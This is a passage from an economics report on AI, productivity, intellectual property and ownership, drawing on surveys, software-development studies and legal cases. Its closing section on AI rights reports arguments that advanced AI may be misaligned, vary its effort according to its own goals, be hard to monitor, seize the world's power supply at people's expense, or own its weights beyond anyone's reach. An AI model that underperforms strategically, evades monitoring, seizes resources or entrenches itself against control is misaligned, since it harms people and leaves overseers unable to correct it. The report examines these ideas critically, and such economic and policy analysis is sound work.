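McKinsey's survey is more useful for measuring how deeply firms use AI. In organizations with revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. In smaller organizations it stayed at 22%. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit, compared with 39% a year earlier, according to IT Brief Australia. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. These are respondents' impressions,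 and companies may differ on what counts as "scaling" an agent beyond the pilot stage, but the results fit a stage in which individuals benefit from AI while their organizations have changed little.

The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported even less, with nine in ten seeing no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. But managers may not be good judges of AI's effects. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study found that firms have become fairly accurate at predicting whether they will use AI but are worse at predicting its effects. About twice as many of McKinsey's respondents expected job cuts in 2025 as reported them a year later.

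### Where the gains stop

The steps between workers getting faster and their firm getting richer are easiest to see in software development, because programmers took up AI early and their tools log each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before the company accepts them.

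The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The records covered 802 developers, but He and colleagues based this figure on the 564 with at least three months of activity. Not all of the increase came from AI. Their preferred estimate, which compared developers with coworkers in the same month, was a rise to 1.46 times the old level. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains, though they probably understate an effect that grows with use.

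The order of events resembles electrification on a small scale. The announcement changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of practice. The gain was 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be chance. Old code may hold programmers back as old mills did their owners, but the newer collections also use more modern technology, so the study can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of its technology.

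The extra work piled up at the review stage. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company then moved much of the reviewing to AI systems. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented on fewer of the changes they approved. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain.

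An organization can therefore replace a human checkpoint within months if it sets the procedure itself. The hospital could quickly change its rule that two people read every scan, but not a state law that requires a licensed physician. The software company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limit on its spending on AI tools. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. He and colleagues treat the company's gains as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

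Much work remains before an accepted code change becomes a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

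| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Since mid-2025, developers have added many more new apps to Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more to Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data aren't enough to determine which.

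Some of the missing output may be software that companies build for themselves, which the marketplaces don't include. Among McKinsey's respondents, 32% said their organization had decided not to buy at least one product because it could build a replacement with AI coding tools. Such replacements save the firm money, but they displace existing output as well as adding to it.

The results also bear on how much reserved tasks could limit growth. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, ρ is the measure of substitution and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 0.25 means a ρ of −3. At that value, tasks are much harder to substitute for one another than in the range of ρ that Erdil and Besiroglu reported, −1.2 to −0.14.

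If ρ were −3 throughout the economy and a tenth of tasks were reserved for people, output could rise about 22-fold as long as workers could move freely into those tasks. The increase would be 100-fold at a ρ of −1. If licensing kept newcomers out of the reserved tasks, output would only about double at a ρ of −3. These figures are the author's own calculations.

The estimate covers one industry in the first months after adoption, so it is weak evidence about the whole economy. People usually find more ways around a shortage when they have years to look, and the gain in releases has already grown from about 10% with the earliest tools to 30% with all three generations. The estimate is better evidence of a delay than of a permanent limit.

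The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor guide to output, though AI companies often cite their own share as a sign of speed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written went from almost nothing to about 90%, while output per developer rose by between half and double. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-written code in GitHub records for *Who is using AI to code?*. According to the summary of their published data, they estimated that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this raised quarterly output by only 3.6%.

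### Staff who don't wait

Individuals have adopted AI faster than their employers have. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. Many of these users work at organizations that have not approved the tool.

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water networks between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at 26 of them described unapproved use of AI as widespread, and one estimated that close to 80 or 90% of people used it this way. The other operator had blocked the tools early.

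Slow procedures were among the reasons. One interviewee said that a company with five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough" to benefit from an emerging technology. Another said that a company on a four-year regulatory cycle could miss opportunities if it hadn't anticipated the investment early. Approving one tool need not take as long as these planning and budget cycles, but a tool that nobody budgeted for may have to wait for the next one. Meanwhile, staff had public chatbots on their phones, and some kept using them even after operators bought approved tools.

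Staff often used AI without approval, but this achieved less than its frequency suggests. They mostly used chatbots to draft reports, summarize regulations and look things up. None of the interviewees knew of unapproved AI agents or of AI in safety-critical systems, although senior managers may not know everything their staff do. An engineer can use a chatbot to summarize a regulation in minutes, but she can't change the maintenance schedule or who signs off a new pump. Official use is limited too, since executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

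Unapproved use might still speed up official adoption. Some operators monitored it instead of blocking it, partly to learn which tools their staff wanted. But it could also delay adoption if it led to a serious leak, which would give managers a reason to tighten the rules. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, though the interviewees considered these incidents minor.

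### New firms against old ones

If old organizations change slowly, new ones may take their customers. A manufacturer building a new factory in 1920 had no belt-driven machinery to replace, and a company founded today has no approval process designed for paper documents. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more than older ones.

The software company's choice of tools illustrates how fast a newcomer can win business where nobody restricts entry. By February 2025 its developers were using Cursor, an AI code editor from a start-up founded in 2022. A year later, about as long as a utility might spend preparing a budget, the company had dropped Cursor and its main tool was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

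The table, again the author's own calculation, shows how the speed at which firms built around AI displace the rest would affect growth. It assumes that these firms start with 1% of all workers and that each of their workers produces three or ten times as much as a worker elsewhere. It also assumes that the ratio of their workers to workers elsewhere rises by a fixed percentage every year, and that people buy everything they make.

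| Yearly rise in the ratio | Years until new firms employ half of all workers | Fastest yearly growth if new firms are 3 times as productive | Fastest yearly growth if they are 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 11 | 11% | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 20% | 43% |

In the table, growth becomes explosive only if the new firms are ten times as productive as the old ones and the ratio of new firms to old doubles every year, and even then it lasts only about four years. Doubling every year is very fast by historical standards. In American factories, the ratio of electric to other mechanical power rose by about 16% a year in the two decades after 1899. Firms staffed mainly by AI could expand faster than the table assumes because they wouldn't need to hire people away from older companies, until they ran short of computing power or customers.

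Older firms might also change before anyone replaces them. The software company in He and colleagues' study had code dating from 2012 and still doubled its number of pull requests in ten months. According to McKinsey's figures, the largest organizations are expanding their use of agents, while smaller ones are not. This counts against the idea that small firms are pulling ahead of large ones, although a small firm is not necessarily a new one. In an open market, entrants may matter most by pushing established firms to reorganize, since a company has a strong reason to give up its old procedures when a rival halves its prices.

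The threat from new competitors is weak where they can't enter. A second water company would have to lay a second set of pipes, hospitals and banks need licences, and courts and ministries have no competitors. These organizations don't necessarily use less AI. In May 2026 about 34% of American finance and insurance businesses used it, compared with about 14% of retailers, although opening a shop is much easier than opening a bank. Health care's rate was 27.6% in October, slightly above the national average, though nursing homes and similar facilities used AI about half as often as doctors' offices. The amount of paperwork in a business seems to predict its AI use better than how easily rivals can enter.

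Protection from new competitors probably affects what an organization does with the time AI saves. If AI spares a hospital's doctors two hours of notes a day, the hospital may treat more patients, or the doctors may go home earlier if no new clinic nearby is competing for those patients. The surveys don't measure this effect, so we can only guess how much slower protected organizations are to reorganize.

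The size of the closed sectors matters as much as their speed. In the most favourable case in the table, the open part of the economy grows by 43% in its best year. If the closed part grew by 3%, the whole economy would grow by less than 30% once closed sectors made up more than about a third of spending. Health care alone accounts for nearly a fifth of spending in the United States.

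## Who owns what AI produces, and whether it matters for growth

A new firm built around AI needs computers before it can win customers from an old one, and investors pay for them when they expect to keep part of the gain. In Jones's model, that part is the inventors' share, which goes to people. An AI system does not receive income itself. When it designs a drug, writes a program or does a day's bookkeeping, a person or company collects the money, or competitors copy the result and nobody collects much.

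Accounting for the sale of AI labour raises the fewest legal problems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them. Developers therefore sell AI labour like any other service, and a contract settles who keeps the results. The large developers generally leave the results to the customer but forbid using them to train a competing model. A contract binds only the people who signed it, so to stop a stranger from copying a drug or a program, its owner needs a patent, a copyright or a well-kept secret.

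### When an AI makes the invention

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patents ruled that only a natural person can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court and the European Patent Office reached the same conclusion, and an Australian appeal court reversed a judge who had sided with Thaler. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office does not check whether an invention meets the legal requirements. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that Thaler could not name DABUS as the inventor but could name himself as the person who had prompted it to produce the invention.

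These cases settle less than they seem to, because Thaler insisted that no human had invented anything. A drug company that wants a patent will name one of its chemists as the inventor, and the harder question is how much of the inventing she must have done herself.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The office had previously used the courts' test for joint inventors, which asks whether a person's contribution was significant enough. It withdrew that approach because an AI cannot be a joint inventor, and now asks only whether a person conceived the invention. That person must have had a specific solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan", and it must have been clear enough for someone of ordinary skill to carry out without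 extensive experiments.

Suppose the chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it returns one with a recipe. She had only a goal before, and although she now has a definite solution in mind, she didn't think of it. The guidance allows inventors to use ideas supplied by other people or AI systems, but it doesn't explain what happens when the AI supplied the whole idea. She would probably get her patent anyway, since the office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. But if her company sued a competitor for copying years later, the competitor could argue in court that she had invented nothing. Competitors will pay lawyers to make that argument only about valuable patents, so the legal doubt is greatest for the inventions that earn the most.

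In the United States, drugs also have a protection that does not depend on a patent or on who invented the molecule. The maker of a new conventional drug gets about five years in which nobody can use its trial data to win approval for a copy, and the maker of a biological drug gets twelve. A company could lose its patent in court and still have several years of sales without cheap copies, though usually fewer than a patent would have given it.

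### When an AI writes or draws

Thaler also tried to register a copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his systems. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That decision leaves the appeals court's ruling in place, but the justices could still take up the issue in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*).

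In the United States, people who use AI to make something can claim copyright in what they contributed. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. Users can still own the copyright in text they wrote, in their selection and arrangement of AI-generated pictures, and in creative changes they made to those pictures. Some other countries grant broader protection. Since 1988, British law has given the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for it, although the government has consulted on dropping the rule. In 2023, a Beijing court recognized a man's copyright in an image he had made with AI by refining his prompts.

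For growth, software matters more than pictures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of proposed code changes carried an AI label by 2026. Some of that code may have no copyright owner under American law. The company probably loses little, because its customers use the program without seeing the code. A developer who publishes AI-written code has less protection, because a licence that limits how others use the code depends on copyright.

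### Whether developers may train on other people's work

Copyright could also raise the cost of building AI. American law lets people use protected works without permission when the use is "fair", which judges decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

The first federal appeals court to apply this rule to AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Judges' opinions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. According to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, a contractor used thousands of headnotes to write questions for about 25,000 memoranda, and ROSS trained its search tool on them. On 29 September 2026 the court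 held that this was not fair use. ROSS sold a substitute for Westlaw at a comparable price, and it could have trained on the free opinions instead.

The judges stressed that they were not deciding about chatbots. ROSS's tool found existing passages and could not write new ones. In June 2025, two judges in California had ruled in cases against chatbot developers, and both found the training itself to be fair use. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup allowed training on books the company had acquired lawfully, but not the library it had built from pirated copies. In the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence, but warned that the result could change if AI output flooded the market for books, as The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) describes.

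The courts disagree most sharply about lost licence fees. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the appeals court counted harm to a developing market in which owners license their works for training. Chhabria had refused to count such fees because he found the reasoning circular. A developer owes a fee only if the use is unfair, so the missing fee can't make it unfair. Baker Botts suggests that the rulings may be consistent if courts look at the purpose of the use first. Lost fees may then decide the case if the AI does much the same thing as the original, but may not matter if it does something quite different.

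The next important ruling may come from New York, where news publishers are suing OpenAI. OpenAI asked the court on 4 September to rule that its training on news articles is fair use, and the judge had not ruled by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary by the newspaper's automated newsroom. Elsewhere, Japan permits most training, and the European Union permits commercial training unless the copyright owner has opted out. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorized.

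Copyright payments by AI developers have so far been small compared with spending on computers. Anthropic settled claims about pirated books for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. If a developer had to pay $3,000 for each of ten million books, it would owe $30 billion, which most new companies could not afford, though the largest could. The largest risk is a bad verdict, because American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed. At that rate, the roughly 500,000 works in the settlement could in theory have cost Anthropic $75 billion.

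Even a reasonable fee would be hard to pay if developers had to find and bargain with millions of owners separately. England's landowners had a similar problem before Parliament resolved their overlapping claims. A society of rights holders would solve it for books by selling one licence that covered everything. The fee would move money from developers to authors, and it would slow growth only to the extent that it discouraged developers from building models.

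### Earning money without a patent or copyright

Companies have long protected inventions without much help from patents. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories and found that managers in most industries rated secrecy and being first to market above patents. Medicines and medical equipment were among the exceptions, because a drug is expensive to test and cheap to copy.

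AI could weaken the advantage of being first. If it let competitors copy a product in a tenth of the time, a two-year lead would shrink to about ten weeks. The inventor would earn a tenth as much before the copies arrived, but would still make a profit if AI had also cut the cost of inventing to a tenth. The incentive to invent would therefore collapse mainly where copying gets much faster but inventing doesn't get much cheaper. Patents and protected trial data would matter more in medicine than in software because medical trials still take years.

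AI developers mostly keep their models on their own computers and sell access, so customers receive answers but not the models' weights. Competitors can still train their own models on those answers, and makers of free models follow behind the leaders, which limits what anyone can charge for older models.

The surest way to earn money from AI is to own the computers it runs on. Two firms can use the same idea at once, but computing time spent on one firm's bookkeeping can't also be spent designing another firm's drug. Even if every model were free, people would need computers to run them, and data centre owners could charge for that. Ordinary property law covers the buildings and chips, and no court is reconsidering it.

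Doubts about who owns chips would hurt growth more than doubts about who invented a molecule. In the equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth accelerates when β, the return to adding machines and AI workers, and r, the return to research, add up to more than 1. If inventors could earn nothing from their inventions and governments paid for no research, r would drop out of the sum. Growth would then stop accelerating, but it could remain fast, since cheap AI workers can drive explosive growth even with fixed technology. If investors could not earn anything from the machines either, nothing would drive growth.

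### What the investment boom shows

Unsettled law on training data and inventorship has not stopped the four companies from building AI. They planned a steep increase in spending for 2026.

But the spending shows what companies expect to earn, and they may be wrong. To earn 10% a year on $725 billion of equipment that wears out in five years, its owners would need about $190 billion a year from it, after paying for electricity and staff. The true figure is lower, because buildings last longer than chips and some of the money goes to warehouses and other non-AI uses. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and in August Reuters reported from a single source that Anthropic's yearly rate had passed $65 billion. Together the two companies' revenue is about $135 billion a year, before costs. The four investors also earn money from other cloud customers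 and from using AI in their own products, so they may recover their money, but they will have to replace their chips several times before anyone knows.

Some of the spending is also defensive, since a company that fears losing search users or cloud customers to a rival may invest even at a poor expected return. Investors in American telephone and internet networks in the late 1990s expected high returns too, and many lost heavily, although the cables they paid for stayed in use. A country can gain from investment that loses money, but the investors are unlikely to finance another round.

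The boom is also still small compared with what explosive growth would need. Erdil and Besiroglu's equations for growth without new ideas imply that the economy grows fastest when about 70% of investment goes into AI workers. At a saving rate of 20%, that is 14% of world output a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the $725 billion is about 0.6% of it. Even if other companies spent as much again, the total would be less than a tenth of the amount required. If spending kept growing at 77% a year, the increase planned for 2026, it would close the gap in about six years. But nobody has shown that investors would invest that much under today's laws or any others.

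### When a few firms capture too much

Growth can also suffer if the companies that already own the computers, the data and the customers take too much of the gains. Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, thinks this happened after the last digital boom. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, he argues that companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart were quick to use digital technology and grew through mergers and acquisitions until their dominance discouraged newcomers. The rate of new firm creation in America fell sharply after 2000. The average mark-up, the gap between price and cost, rose as firms with high mark-ups gained market share, though most firms did not raise theirs. Productivity growth then slowed even though the technology kept improving.

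Dominance can slow invention. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from its AI model and could earn $12 billion from a better one. Developing the better model would gain the company only $2 billion a year, while a newcomer that used it to take the whole market would gain $12 billion. The company has no strong reason to hurry if the newcomer can't get chips or data, but if the newcomer can, the company risks losing its $10 billion a year and will invest to stay ahead.

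Firms still need some profit to innovate. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation among British firms was highest at a moderate level of competition. Firms with no rivals had little reason to innovate, and firms with very many had little profit to gain from it.

Some evidence suggests that dominant firms caused the American slowdown, but it isn't conclusive. The rate of new business formation had been falling since the late 1970s, before most of these companies existed. A workforce that grows more slowly leaves less room for new firms, and productivity also slowed in countries without digital giants of their own. Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that federal regulation could not explain the decline in new firms, which is consistent with Aghion's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

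Aghion sees the same pattern starting in AI, where a few firms dominate cloud computing and specialized chips. He estimates that AI could raise productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year for a decade, and fears a burst of growth followed by stagnation. He recommends open-source models, access to training data and stricter competition rules for the companies that supply AI, and warns that too much regulation would hurt start-ups more than large firms. Expensive licences for training data could have the same effect.

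So far, competition between developers looks stronger than Aghion's comparison implies. Several companies released leading models within weeks of one another in September 2026, and the software company in He and colleagues' study changed its main AI tool within a year. Chips are a better example of his worry, since Nvidia alone sold $89 billion of data-centre equipment in a single quarter. High chip profits attract competitors, but meanwhile they raise the price of every AI worker.

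### Taxes, public stakes and seizure

The larger the gains from AI, the more reason a government has to take some of them. Carvalho worries that AI companies will escape taxation, while their investors worry that they won't. Companies can move their profits to tax havens, but a finished data centre has to stay where the government can tax it.

How much growth would slow depends on how much investment falls. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without new ideas, the growth rate is proportional to the share of output reinvested. At their estimate of $15,000 for an AI worker, reinvesting 20% gives growth of about 30% a year. If fear of losing the proceeds halved the share to 10%, growth would fall to about 15%. To restore the old rate, the cost of an AI worker would have to fall to about $5,600, which would take about three and a half years if hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years.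 A lasting but moderate loss of confidence would therefore probably delay explosive growth less than slow adoption of AI would. Apart from the $15,000 estimate, these figures are this report's own calculations from the model.

A heavy tax does not have to cause such a loss. Norway taxes oil profits at 78%, and companies still drill, partly because the state covers a similar share of their costs through deductions and refunds. Companies also know the rules before they start. A government that invested its revenue in more chips could raise the share that is reinvested.

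Changing ownership terms after companies have invested does more harm than changing them beforehand. In August 2025, the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. Intel agreed, and the sum was modest, but investors in subsidized AI factories might now wonder what else the government could ask for later. Venezuela went much further in 2007, when it took over foreign companies' oil projects. Its oil output later fell by more than half, though mismanagement, low prices and American sanctions also contributed.

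Seizing some people's property also frightens others. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not get it back and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant.

Governments have a reason not to seize AI data centres that does not apply to oil fields. An oil field can produce for decades after a seizure, but AI chips lose much of their value within several years. A government that seized data centres would soon have to buy new chips, either with public money or with money from investors who might fear another seizure. A government in a hurry, or one that expected AI to give it lasting power, might seize them anyway.

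### Letting AI systems own property

Salib and Goldstein go beyond the question of which people own the output and propose that AI systems as capable as humans should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. Utah and Idaho have moved the other way and passed laws that forbid treating AI as a legal person.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for AI rights. It expects advanced AI to be partly misaligned, so that it will sometimes pursue goals people don't want. If the AI's owner takes everything it earns, it has no reason to work hard or to invent. The owner may also keep it from work where it would be more useful. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic. And since the AI owns nothing, a court can't make it pay for damage it causes.

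They support this with the history of unfree labour. They cite an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's output by nearly 18%. In East Germany's planned economy, energy workers were less than half as productive as those in West Germany, though the two countries' power stations differed in more than their labour systems.

Whether AIs are comparable to serfs depends mainly on what makes an AI willing to work. A serf gets tired and would rather farm for himself, whereas an AI's willingness comes from its training, so a developer can train it to put in more effort. Goldstein and Salib reply that today's systems already adjust their output according to whether it serves their goals, and that monitoring advanced AI would be difficult and expensive. If they are right, paying an AI might get more work out of it than giving it orders. But if developers learned to build systems that reliably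 do what people want, most of the economic argument would no longer apply.

People would also lose resources under the proposal. Goldstein and Salib suppose that AI systems end up consuming half of all resources, and argue that faster growth would eventually make up for the loss. If rights raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, people would need 36 years to be as well off as they would have been without AI rights, and if rights raised it from 20% to 30%, about nine years. If rights instead raised output only once, as abolishing serfdom did, people would never catch up, because half of an economy that is 18% larger is only 59% of the original.

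If AI systems owned what they earned, developers would also lose part of their reward and might build fewer such systems. Goldstein and Salib suggest giving developers a share of their creations' earnings. That works only if the AI earns more than it costs to run. An AI can copy itself, and the copies would compete for the same jobs until their pay fell close to the price of the computing they use. Most of the money would then go to the owners of the chips. Copying also makes it unclear who would hold the rights, since a thousand copies might count as one owner or a thousand.

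Whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything depends on whether people still have something to sell, according to a reply to a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* on the forum LessWrong. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI became better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she could bill $500 in that time. An AI short of computing power could likewise hire people for work that would otherwise use its chips.

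This no longer holds if the AI is short of something people also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Very fast growth might make such a shortage more likely, because it is easier to make more chips than to find more land and energy.

Some people who favour AI autonomy accept that humans would lose influence. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares humans with aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution, many of whom grew richer even as their class lost its dominance. But aristocrats owned land that factories and railways needed, and they lived among people who shared most of their laws and customs.

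Salib and Goldstein make the proposal mainly for safety, which matters here because a war with AI would end growth. In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gains 5,000, two sides that attack each other gain 1,000 each, and a trade brings each side 3. After 1,667 trades, peace is worth more than a surprise attack.

That count ignores impatience. They say that allowing for it would simply mean more trades, but this is true only if the two sides discount later trades very little. If each side values each trade 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 300. Peace is worth more than a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% a trade. Two sides that trade every day could meet that condition while discounting the future by about 20% a year, but two that trade once a month could discount it by only about 0.7%. If the gains from each trade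 grew faster than the two sides discounted them, the total would grow without limit, so rapid growth could make peace more attractive. These results depend on the payoffs, which are only illustrative.

Another objection is that only conscious beings can have legal status. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) responds that corporations, trusts and states have it without being conscious. This shows that a legislature could give AI legal status, but not that it should. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should ever be able to take them away. Developers would then find it hard to sell access to a model they no longer owned, and lenders might refuse to finance chips they could not repossess.

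*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) offers a narrower version, for AI agents with no identifiable owner. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. If such an agent held some money, a court could similarly hear a claim against the agent, and a business it had harmed could seek compensation from that money. This would make it safer to deal with these agents, but it wouldn't change who collects the gains from the rest of the AI workforce.
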